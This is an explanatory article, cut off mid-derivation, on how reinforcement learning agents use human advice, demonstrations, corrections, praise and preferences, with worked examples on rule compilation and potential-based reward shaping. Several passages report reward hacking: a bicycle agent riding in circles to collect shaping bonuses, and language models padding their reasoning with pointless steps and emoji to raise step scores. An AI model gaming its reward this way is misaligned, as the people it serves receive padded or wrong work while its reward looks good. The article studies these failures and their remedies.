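# How reinforcement learning agents learn from human advice, teaching and preferences

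## What a reinforcement learner does and what a person can tell it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and receiving numerical rewards for the results. It differs from supervised learning, the kind behind most image classifiers, where every training example comes with the right answer. A reward only measures how well things went, so the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it. People can speed up or steer the agent's learning by stating a rule, demonstrating the task, pushing a robot off its path, praising or scolding the agent, or picking the better of two attempts. Researchers have built learning methods around each of these signals but disagree, sometimes sharply, about what the signals mean.

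### States, actions and returns

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) study what a robot can learn when a person pushes it. They use a task in which a robot arm carries a full mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table, with someone sitting nearby. The arm's state at any moment includes the position and speed of each joint and, for this task, the tilt of the mug. The agent picks an action, such as a set of motor torques. The arm then moves into a new state, and the agent receives a reward. This loop repeats until the mug is on the table or has fallen to the floor.

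The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This assumption is easy to violate by accident. If the state leaves out how full the mug is, the same tilt will spill coffee on some days and not on others, and no rule that uses only the state can distinguish the two cases.

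A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for every state, a probability for each action. The aim is a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now, and one 17 steps away is worth 0.84. Too low a γ makes an agent short-sighted. For an arm that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. If carrying the mug takes ten seconds, the reward for setting it down is multiplied by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, when the arm lifts the mug.

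Comparing actions requires expected returns. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. So the state value is an average of the Q-values, with the policy's own probabilities as weights. The advantage is the difference between the two,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

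and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

Suppose the arm has cleared the cabinet and a laptop lies between it and the table. The arm can swing straight across the laptop, go round with the mug held high, or go round with the mug low and level. These actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. If the policy swings across 98 per cent of the time and tries each detour 1 per cent of the time, the state value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.03, so the high detour has an advantage of 2 − 1.03 = +0.97. If the policy improves until it takes the low detour 98 per cent of the time and each of the other paths 1 per cent of the time, the state value rises to 2.97 and the advantage of the high detour falls to −0.97.

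| Policy in this state | State value | Advantage of swinging across (Q = 1) | Advantage of the high detour (Q = 2) | Advantage of the low detour (Q = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always swings across | 1.03 | −0.03 | +0.97 | +1.97 |
| Picks all three equally often | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Nearly always takes the low detour | 2.97 | −1.97 | −0.97 | +0.03 |

The high detour is the same motion with the same consequences in every row. The Q-values stay fixed because the policy changes only in this one state, and the arm never returns to it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) use three such actions, without the numbers, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* to argue that a sensible teacher might praise a mediocre action early and scold the agent for it later. In the table, the best action's advantage also shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it.

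The optimal advantage compares an action with the best possible policy rather than the agent's current one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) defines it as the optimal Q-value minus the optimal state value, so it is never positive. It is zero for the low detour, −1 for the high one and −2 for the swing across.

### Why involve a person at all

An agent that knew the transition and reward functions could compute the best policy directly, at least with few enough states and actions. Usually it knows neither, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, including some that look poor so far, because its estimates may be wrong. This can take a very large number of attempts. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, note that learning time grows with the size of the environment until finding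 the best policy becomes impractical. The problem is worse when reward is sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action. If the arm earns a reward only for a full mug on the table, and getting there takes fifteen correct choices in a row, each among three actions, random behaviour succeeds about once in 14 million tries, and a real arm would wear out before then.

A person often knows something that would make most of those tries unnecessary. Bignold and colleagues give the example of poisonous berries. You can learn that they are poisonous by eating some and falling ill, or a companion can tell you beforehand. The companion can help even without knowing the whole way home.

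People are also involved because the reward itself is hard to write down. According to the "reward hypothesis", which Murphy traces to Richard Sutton, everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. Someone who accepts this still has to find the right signal. If the arm earns one point for putting a mug on the table and loses a little for each second it takes, the best policy is to rush the mug across the laptop. If spilling is also penalised, the arm may instead move the mug slowly and without spilling, but past the seated person's face. Murphy classes such cases as reward hacking, where the agent maximises the reward as written but the user does not get what they wanted.

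Losey and colleagues, like much of robotics, write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the motion, such as the mug's tilt or its height above the table, minus a cost for the person's own effort. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights, which differ between people and may change from one day to the next. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which also uses the example of a robot fetching coffee, adds that the list of features can itself be wrong. It may lack the laptop, include a bowl that nobody cares about, or track "laptop" when the person is concerned about electronics in general.

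In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write that defining a valid reward function for many real problems is as hard as solving them. They add that there may be no true reward to find when the only standard is a person's changeable taste.

The effect of an error depends on which of these reasons applies. When the task already has a correct reward, bad guidance mostly slows learning, because the agent can keep collecting rewards and find out that the teacher was wrong, provided its algorithm lets the reward override the guidance. When the person's signals are the only source of the reward, nothing in the environment can correct a misinterpretation of them, so the agent pursues the wrong goal and gets better at it with practice.

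### What each kind of guidance asks of the teacher

The kinds of guidance differ most plainly in what the teacher, the person who guides the agent, must be able to do. To give advice, the teacher must put a rule into words or code, such as "when you pass the laptop, keep the mug low", but need not be able to carry a mug. To give a demonstration, the teacher must perform the task, for instance by leading the robot's slack arm from cabinet to table while the robot records states and actions. A correction changes the motion while it is under way, as when the teacher pushes down on an arm that holds the mug too high. The teacher must notice the fault in time and know a better motion. Evaluative feedback is approval or disapproval of what the agent has just done, such as saying "good" as the mug comes level, and the teacher only has to be able to judge an action. To state a preference, the teacher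 watches the robot carry the mug twice and says which attempt was better, without having to say how good either was or describe a perfect one.

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, found that researchers use "advice" to mean rules, instructions, praise and occasionally even demonstrations. Their definition covers any teaching signal that the teacher can give without executing the task, which includes praise and many corrections. The narrower sense, a statement of what to do or avoid when some condition holds, makes it easier to separate advice from other signals. Najar and Chetouani also distinguish guidance, which informs the agent about future actions, from feedback, which informs it about past ones. A teacher might say "Lower!" as the arm approaches the laptop and "too high" once it has passed. Both may come from the same thought, but the agent has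 to attach them to different states.

Feedback that takes little effort to give tends to carry less information. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid with a rug. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one comparison divides the possible weights with a plane and rules out those on one side. A demonstration leaves fewer possibilities, because it implies that the person preferred that path to every other path they could have shown. If a teacher compares two runs that both end with the mug on the table, the choice gives no evidence that reaching the table matters.

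### What the signal is evidence of

Jeon and colleagues offer a general way to work out what each of these signals is evidence of, which is to treat it as a choice. The person did this instead of something else, and people tend to choose what leads to higher reward, though not without error. To draw a conclusion, the designer has to decide what the alternatives were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. For example, someone who hits the off switch as the arm swings towards the laptop could have done nothing. Hitting the switch stands for an arm frozen in mid-air and doing nothing stands for the completed swing, so the person evidently prefers the frozen arm. However, the designer mostly cannot observe the alternatives and has to guess them. If the guess is wrong, the agent may infer a worse reward from sensible behaviour.

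People demonstrate the motions they can manage, and a seven-jointed arm is awkward to guide by hand, so the natural assumption that a demonstration is optimal or nearly so can be wrong. Even a flawless demonstration is ambiguous. If the person keeps the arm low and to the left of the laptop, they could be trying to protect the laptop, or they could equally just prefer the left side of the table.

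Researchers have interpreted corrections in more ways than any other kind of human input. Traditional robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then returns to its old path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push as information about what the person wants from the rest of the task. How much it reveals is debatable, since someone who presses the arm down may also accidentally tilt a mug it is holding. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, infers only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, not necessarily the best. Wang also treats the timing of the push as evidence, because a person who lets the arm move for four seconds before stepping in reveals something about how they judged the motion during that time.

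MacGlashan and colleagues interpret praise as a comment on the agent's behaviour relative to its current policy. The more obvious reading, that praise is a reward for the agent to maximise, can make a consistent teacher seem to contradict themselves. For example, a teacher whose approval follows the advantage will praise the high detour while the arm is still swinging across the laptop, and criticise it once the arm has learned the low route. An agent that stores both signals as the reward for the detour will have contradictory records. Preferences are ambiguous in a similar way. A teacher who picks one carry over another may be adding up how well each went (the reward) or judging how far each movement fell short of the best one available (the optimal advantage).

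Advice has the same problem, even though the person says what they mean. A robot told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" can comply by never picking up the mug. Jeon and colleagues would rule this out by considering what else the person might have said, since anyone who wanted the arm to stay still would have asked for that. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* treats the same sentence as evidence about which features matter, and uses demonstrations to learn how much they matter. The sentence's words and grammar don't settle whether the robot should also avoid spilling coffee on the phone next to the laptop.

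## Advice written as rules

A teacher can remove some of the ambiguity in "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" by writing the advice in a formal language, where every term has a fixed meaning. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed a program that would take advice in this form, called the advice taker. A person would improve its behaviour just by making statements to it, and would need to know little about its inner workings.

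McCarthy's example is a trip to the airport. The program has facts, such as that the person is at a desk and that the desk and the car are at home. It also has general rules, such as when a person can walk or drive from one place to another. The goal is another statement, want(at(I, airport)). From sixteen such premises, the program deduces that walking to the car and then driving will get the person to the airport. Its last deduction, do(go(desk, car, walking)), triggers the first action. To let the program include buses in its plans, someone would add a few statements about buses without changing the program itself.

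The advice taker had no way to learn from experience. Arthur Samuel's draughts program already learned in a limited way, by adjusting the weights it gave to various factors in a position. McCarthy wanted programs to discover far more abstract things, but he argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, so he left learning for later. One of the airport premises is that a person who has gone to a place is now there. If the car failed to start, nothing in the proposal would correct that premise.

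According to course notes from Cardiff University, researchers made very few attempts to build advice-taking systems until the late 1970s, when work on expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) gave them a reason to. Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow then divided the job into steps, and Cardiff University's *Automated Advice Taking* lists five. The program requests advice, interprets it by translating it into an internal representation, operationalises it by turning that into something it can carry out, integrates it with its existing rules without creating contradictions, and evaluates the result by checking for errors. RAND's *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, by the same three researchers, describes using unwelcome outcomes to find and repair faulty advice, which McCarthy had put off.

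Operationalising was the hard step, because people tend to name a result and leave out the actions that produce it. In the card game hearts, "avoid taking points" is clear and sound advice, but a player can't simply choose to do it, because whoever wins the trick takes the points, and that depends on cards that other players have yet to put down. To be usable, the advice has to become something like "play a card lower than the highest one on the table", and translating it takes knowledge of the game that the advice doesn't contain. Mostow wrote a program to make such translations for hearts. The alternative was to give experts good editing tools and let them write the detailed rules themselves.

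### Compiling a rule into a network

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) let a person watch an agent play a game and add advice at any moment. The person writes rules in a small programming language whose terms already refer to the agent's sensors and actions, so a compiler can convert them into a form the agent can use. The agent then evaluates the advice through reinforcement learning. It is a Q-learner with a neural network that takes sensor readings as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action.

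*Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, lecture notes on the work by Nandivada (2000), gives two sample rules. In the first, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north. The second is a loop. When the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near and it is possible to push east, the agent should keep pushing east and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded. Someone has to define terms such as "near" and "surrounded" beforehand, but later advice can use or revise those definitions.

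The compiler extends KBANN, a method from Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, that converts a set of rules into a network giving the same answers as the rules. Training on examples then improves the network. Each condition becomes a hidden unit, a node between the network's inputs and outputs, with activation

1 / (1 + e^−(input − bias)),

where the input is the sum of the incoming signals, each multiplied by the weight on its link. The activation is close to 1 when the input is well above the bias and close to 0 when it is well below. Lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000) give the settings. A condition that must hold gets a link of weight w, and one that must not hold gets −w. If a rule joins n required conditions with "and", the bias is nw minus a margin. For "or" it is w minus the margin.

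The first sample rule has two required conditions, so with w = 4 and a margin of 2, the bias is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. With an enemy to the west and an obstacle to the north, the input is 8 and the activation is 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. With only one of them present, the input is 4 and the activation is 0.12. With neither, the activation is 0.002. The compiler then links this unit to the output for moving east. Suppose this link has a weight of 1, and the network had estimated Q-values of 0.5 for moving east and 0.9 for the best other action. When both conditions hold, the estimate for moving east rises to 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38 and the agent goes east. When only one holds, the estimate is 0.62 and the agent still takes the other action.

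The network needs memory to make the second move in the plan. Another hidden unit switches on when the plan starts, and at the next time step the network receives that unit's previous activation and the agent's previous action as extra inputs. If the plan had started and the agent moved east, a further unit raises the Q-value of moving north. Otherwise, that unit stays off and the plan ends. A loop works the same way, with a unit that keeps itself on until the stopping condition holds.

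From then on, the rule is just part of the network. After every move, the learner adjusts the weights to bring its estimate for the action it took closer to the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. If moving east between the enemy and the obstacle keeps ending in capture, the weight of the new link falls until the advice no longer affects the choice. Learning can also add a condition that the teacher forgot, because KBANN includes links from inputs that the rule doesn't mention, with weights that start near zero and can grow during training.

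### How well the compiled advice worked

The test was a game on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent collects rewards, avoids or eliminates enemies, and can move or push in four directions or stay still. A game ends when an enemy captures the agent or after 500 steps. Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 games, added one of four sets of advice, and trained them for another 2,000. The agents without advice trained for all 3,000. Nandivada's notes give these averages:

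| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies eliminated | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Every set of advice raised total reinforcement, by between 30 and 52 per cent. Advice on eliminating enemies nearly tripled the number eliminated, and advice on being surrounded gave the longest survival. Extra hidden units might help a network whatever they contain, but they would be unlikely to produce gains that match the advice so closely.

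Gustafson (2000) objected in a student review of the work, *Paper Review #5*, that a bigger network may need more training to refine, so the results don't establish that advice saves training. The objection is partly right. The advised agents did better after the same number of games, but a comparison at one point in training doesn't show how many games the others would have needed to catch up, or whether they ever would.

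In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) also varied when agents received advice. Agents advised at the start, after 1,000 games or after 2,000 games ended up with about the same reinforcement, so a teacher can wait to see what the agent gets wrong before writing any advice. They found that a second round of advice brought further gains, and that their method was more powerful than a naive technique for using advice.

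These experiments did little to test the claim that learning cancels bad advice, because the advice was good. Yong, Stanley and colleagues tested it in *Incorporating Advice into Neuroevolution of Adaptive Agents* (2006) by turning a good rule into a bad one. They compiled rules in much the same way but improved the networks by evolution, in which the program copies and randomly alters the best networks and discards the worst. In their video game, about 50 simulated robots had to reach a flag behind a wall. The researchers added a rule for going round the right-hand side to the networks of 20 robots. The advised population learned faster and reached a higher level of performance.

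After 600 generations, the researchers changed the task so that the robots had to go round the left-hand side. The advised population's lead grew, even though its advice was now wrong, because evolution could correct the bad rule more easily than it could change behaviour that the other population had discovered for itself. When the right-hand route became correct again, the two populations did equally well. The result is encouraging, but a rule with nothing useful in it would be a harder test. The wrong rule here was still partly useful, because "go round the right" and "go round the left" both involve turning away from the flag and following the wall, which is the part that takes time to discover.

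### Preferring one action to another

A rule in Maclin and Shavlik's system raises a Q-value by some amount, and the teacher has little idea what amount is reasonable. A later method made this problem explicit by requiring the teacher to supply the number. In simulated football, a rule might state that if the player is within 15 metres of the goal and the angle between the goal's centre and the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees, the Q-value of shooting is at least 1. Few football coaches could say why the minimum should be 1. *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression* (Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, 2005) instead lets the teacher write "prefer Shoot to Pass" under the same conditions.

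Formally, the advice is

Bx ≤ d ⟹ Q_p(x) − Q_n(x) ≥ β.

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the state, and B and d encode the conditions. The preferred action is p, the other is n, and β is a small margin. For the football rule, B and d have two rows, one for distance ≤ 15 and one for −angle ≤ −25. The method is a type of kernel regression, which can fit curved functions. In their experiments, Maclin and colleagues used the simpler form Q_a(x) = w_a·x + b_a, with weights w_a and a constant b_a for each action a.

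The advice covers infinitely many states, so a program can't check them one by one. Maclin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. The rule holds throughout its region if there are non-negative numbers u for which

w_p − w_n + Bᵀu = 0 and −dᵀu + b_p − b_n ≥ β.

To see why, suppose that a rule's only condition is a distance of at most 15 metres, and that shooting beats passing by 2 − 0.1 × distance. The gap shrinks as the player moves away, so it is smallest at 15 metres, where it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. With u = 0.1, the first equation holds and the left side of the second is also 0.5. If β is 0.1, the rule holds at 15 metres and therefore at every shorter distance.

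Experience may contradict the rule, so the learner treats these conditions as soft constraints, which it can break at a price. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, summarise what it minimises as

model size + C × data misfit + μ × advice misfit.

If the best fit to the data makes the gap at 15 metres −0.3, the rule is off by 0.4 there. The learner then either accepts a penalty for the mismatch or fits the data less closely. Torrey and colleagues write that the agent can follow the advice, follow it approximately or ignore it. They used the same method with rules that a program had extracted from an agent's experience in one football task, giving them as advice to an agent learning another. *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, by Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues, describes a simpler variant that attaches the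 constraints only to data points that match the rule's conditions, which avoids reasoning about the whole region.

The 2005 experiment used two attackers and a goalkeeper. Attackers who choose actions at random score in fewer than 3 per cent of games. Over 25,000 games, agents with preference advice earned more reward than agents with advice about Q-values or agents with no advice (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The two advised groups received similar but not identical rules, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

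The penalty for breaking the advice also shrank over time, in proportion to e^(−games/2500). It fell to 14 per cent of its starting value by game 5,000 and to less than 0.01 per cent by game 25,000. Yet the advised agents were still ahead at the end, when the penalty was almost zero. This is probably because the learner refits its model every 100 games and draws half of its examples from all its past games, so an agent that shot at sensible moments early on has more goals to learn from later.

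### Advice about the order of events

All these rules name actions, but a teacher often knows what should happen without knowing which actions will achieve it. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2017) write advice in linear temporal logic, a notation engineers developed for checking how systems behave over time. It adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "next" (○) to ordinary logic. "Get the key and then go to the door" becomes ◇(at(key) ∧ ○◇at(door)), and "never step on the nail" becomes □¬at(nail).

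A program converts each formula into a small graph that tracks the agent's progress. In the graph for the key and the door, the agent starts at a node whose outgoing edge is labeled at(key). Reaching the key moves the agent to a second node, whose edge is labeled at(door). The current node determines which part of the advice applies. Stepping on a nail permanently violates "never step on the nail", but the program then returns to the previous node so that the advice still applies to the remaining nails.

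Advice written as rules still has to be made executable, because an agent can't follow "get the key" if it doesn't know how to approach a key. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent a rough estimate that ignores walls of the number of steps from any square to any object. If the agent is three squares to the left of the key, the estimate after one move to the right is two steps, even if a wall is in the way.

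The learner is a variant of R-MAX, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment by recording what each action does. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not yet tried in a given state earns the maximum possible reward, so the agent keeps heading for the nearest untried one. The advice changes only which untried action comes next. The agent prefers actions that seem to make the most progress toward satisfying the advice and postpones those that would break it, but it eventually tries every action it can reach. Its model is then complete, and it plans from the model alone. The method therefore converges to an optimal policy if actions have fixed outcomes, and to a nearly optimal one if outcomes are partly random, however bad the advice, but this guarantee doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses while exploring.

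One test used a room with a key, a locked door and many nails. An agent advised to get the key quickly learned a policy that followed the advice. Plain R-MAX did badly at first but reached the best policy sooner because it had explored more systematically. On another map, advice that sent the agent far from any good route gave comparable results. Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried a deliberately harmful rule, "step on every nail", with a second learning algorithm in a world with random outcomes. They describe their approach as robust to misleading advice.

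Harder maps had four rooms in a row and many holes. Falling into a hole lost the agent 1,000 points and ended the episode. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch every key and take it to a door did not help, because the agent always fell into a hole first. The agent did better with advice to avoid holes and nails, and best with both pieces of advice.

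### A rule that is right 98 times in 100

The advice about keys and doors helped almost everywhere on those maps, but following it next to a hole was fatal. The damage such a rule does depends on whether the learner treats it as a command, a starting point or evidence. For example, the robot arm from the previous section might be given the rule "when you pass the laptop, keep the mug low". Passing low is normally worth 3, and passing high is worth 2. But on 2 passes in 100, a glass vase stands beside the laptop, and an arm that passes low knocks it over, which is worth −60.

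An agent that treats the rule as a command averages 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × (−60) = 1.74 per pass, however long it runs. Although the rule is right 98 per cent of the time, the agent would do better to ignore it and always pass high, which averages 2.00. The best policy passes high only when the vase is there and averages 2.98. Toro Icarte and colleagues prefer advice to hard constraints for this reason, since a constraint that is even slightly wrong can exclude the best policy. Some systems carry this risk. For example, Maclin and colleagues note that the learners in Andre and Russell's 2001 programming language for agents treat every command as fully correct.

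If the rule is only a starting point, as in Maclin and Shavlik's network, the agent can learn from experience to override it. Suppose the agent stores a separate value for passing low beside a vase, starts it at 3 because of the advice, and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. After one broken vase, which scores −60, the value is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−60) = −3.3, and the agent passes high from then on whenever it detects a vase. If its sensors don't register vases, the same accident lowers the value of passing low everywhere. The agent then abandons a rule that was nearly always right, until the results of random exploration lead it back.

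Advice against an action is harder to unlearn than advice to take one. An agent that follows a bad recommendation sees the result, but it can discover that a prohibition is bad only by trying the forbidden action while exploring. The football agents chose at random only 2.5 per cent of the time. R-MAX avoids this problem because it tries every action it can reach. It would learn the policy worth 2.98, provided the state includes the vase, but it would also swing a full mug across the laptop at least once.

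Soft constraints come closest to treating the rule as evidence, since the learner weighs the rule against its data. Even so, Maclin and colleagues reduce the weight of the advice according to the number of games played, whether or not the rule has failed. They also measure misfit by adding up absolute errors, and the single number that minimises that sum is the median. If the state leaves out the vase, the median of 98 threes and two −60s is 3, so the learner would rate the low pass as highly as before and go on breaking vases. Squared errors would give the average, 1.74, and the arm would pass high instead.

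None of these learners avoids the first accident, because none has information about which situations the teacher had in mind. Yong and colleagues let the teacher attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to a rule, which sets how readily evolution may alter it, but the confidence applies to the whole rule, so the teacher can't use it to mark the vase as the doubtful case. If the teacher thinks of the vase before the accident, they can mark it by adding "unless there is a vase", which in a compiled network is one more link, with weight −w.

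## Advice as extra reward that leaves the goal unchanged

A teacher can reward the agent for following a rule instead of compiling the rule into its network. The agent learns from R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is a shaping reward, added to speed up learning. If the rule is "Keep the mug low near the laptop", the arm gets a small bonus each time it does so, which gives it useful feedback long before the mug reaches the table. But the agent maximises the total, so it may neglect the task if the bonuses outweigh the task's own reward.

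### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first attempts, as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Part of every circle leads towards the goal, so the agent collected the bonus again on each lap.

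Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the fault on a 20 × 20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and every move right or down earns a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the shortest route has a return of about 32, while stepping right and left forever has a return of about 50. The agent got worse with practice because it discovered such a cycle.

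Language models also learn to exploit such loops. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on maths problems with a reward for a correct final answer, plus a second model's score for each reasoning step. The trained model learned to add pointless steps, eventually single words and emoji, because these also earned positive scores. It ended up less accurate than a model trained on the final answer alone. One of their remedies sets the reward for each step to the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, which limits the total however many steps the model adds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts 0.3 when a model loops without reaching the answer, but this only works on loops that the scoring model detects.

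Giving the agent each bonus only once would stop it from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. But, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out, a one-time bonus can still change which path is best. The agent may, for example, take a detour to collect it.

### Paying for progress and charging for retreat

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The teacher gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks, such as how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

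F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a better state usually earns a payment, and moving back incurs a charge. Over a whole path, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The bonuses therefore add up to −Φ(s₀) on every path from s₀, so they shift the return of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The same sum, started from any state and action, gives

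Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the Q-value with the bonus included. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action is still the best. Klassen adds that this holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Suppose the robot arm has three states: at the cabinet, halfway, and at the table, where the episode ends. Reaching the table earns a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2, 4 and 0. Moving from the cabinet to halfway adds an extra reward of 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, going back adds −2.2, and the last move to the table adds −4. The accompanying table compares these extra rewards with a flat bonus of 3 for each move from the cabinet to halfway.

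| Path from the cabinet | Task reward alone | With the flat bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the table | 9.00 | 12.00 | 7.00 |
| Back to the cabinet once, then to the table | 7.29 | 12.72 | 5.29 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0.00 | 15.79 | −2.00 |

The flat bonus reverses the order, so the arm would never deliver the mug. The potential-based bonus lowers every return by exactly 2, the potential of the cabinet. On the direct path, for instance, the bonus adds up to 1.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.

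The arm loses 4 on its last, successful move because the table, as a final state, has a potential of zero. When an episode ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) has no time to shrink, so it could differ between paths. The usual solution is to give every final state a potential of zero, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits to later work by Grześ. If the table had a potential of −20 instead, the direct path would return 9 − 2 − 0.81 × 20 = −9.2, and the arm would do better by moving back and forth forever, which would return −2.

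Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, only a potential-based bonus is certain to preserve the best policy. Other forms can be safe when the designer knows more about the task. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take the proof to mean that every useful bonus must be potential-based, which is a stronger claim.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner that gets no bonus but starts with its Q-values set to the potential. Bahrpeyma limits the result to learners that store a separate value for each state and action and choose actions using only the differences between Q-values. For such learners, the advice is a starting point that experience can override, like a compiled rule.

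The best potential is the optimal state value, which is 9 at the cabinet and 10 halfway. With these potentials, the arm's total reward is 0 for each correct move and 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 for going back. These totals are the optimal advantages of the moves, so the arm could act perfectly by looking one step ahead. A teacher rarely knows the optimal values, but Ng and colleagues noted that potentials very different from them can still help.

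### Potentials for actions

People's advice is often about what to do in a state rather than how good the state is. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The bonuses cancel as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, by picking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

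These potentials are easy to misuse. Suppose a teacher wants the arm to pass the laptop low, so she gives that action a potential of 1 and every other action 0. When the arm passes low, its next action has a potential of 0, so it receives a bonus of γ × 0 − 1 = −1, which is a penalty for following the advice. Brys and Taylor, in *Speeding up a Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to show how hard it is to choose potentials that have the desired effect. If the agent adds the potential back, the penalty does no lasting harm, because the 1 it adds offsets the 1 it lost. An agent that skips this step may learn to avoid the recommended action.

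Harutyunyan and colleagues describe another case, in which an expert recommends the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, without knowing that the first state leads to the second. Ignoring discounting, the bonus for taking it in the first state is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice there has no effect.

They also tested potentials of this kind on cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The advice was to push in the direction the pole is leaning. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents that used the advice directly as a potential kept the pole up for an average of 80 steps at the end of training, compared with 5,115 for agents without advice. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents that used the advice averaged 8,618 steps, so the same advice could help a lot or do serious harm depending on the discount factor.

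### The dispute over turning any advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let the expert write an ordinary reward for good behaviour, R†, and have the program find a suitable potential. Their method learns a second value function, Φ, alongside the agent's Q-values, with −R† as its reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies on average

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

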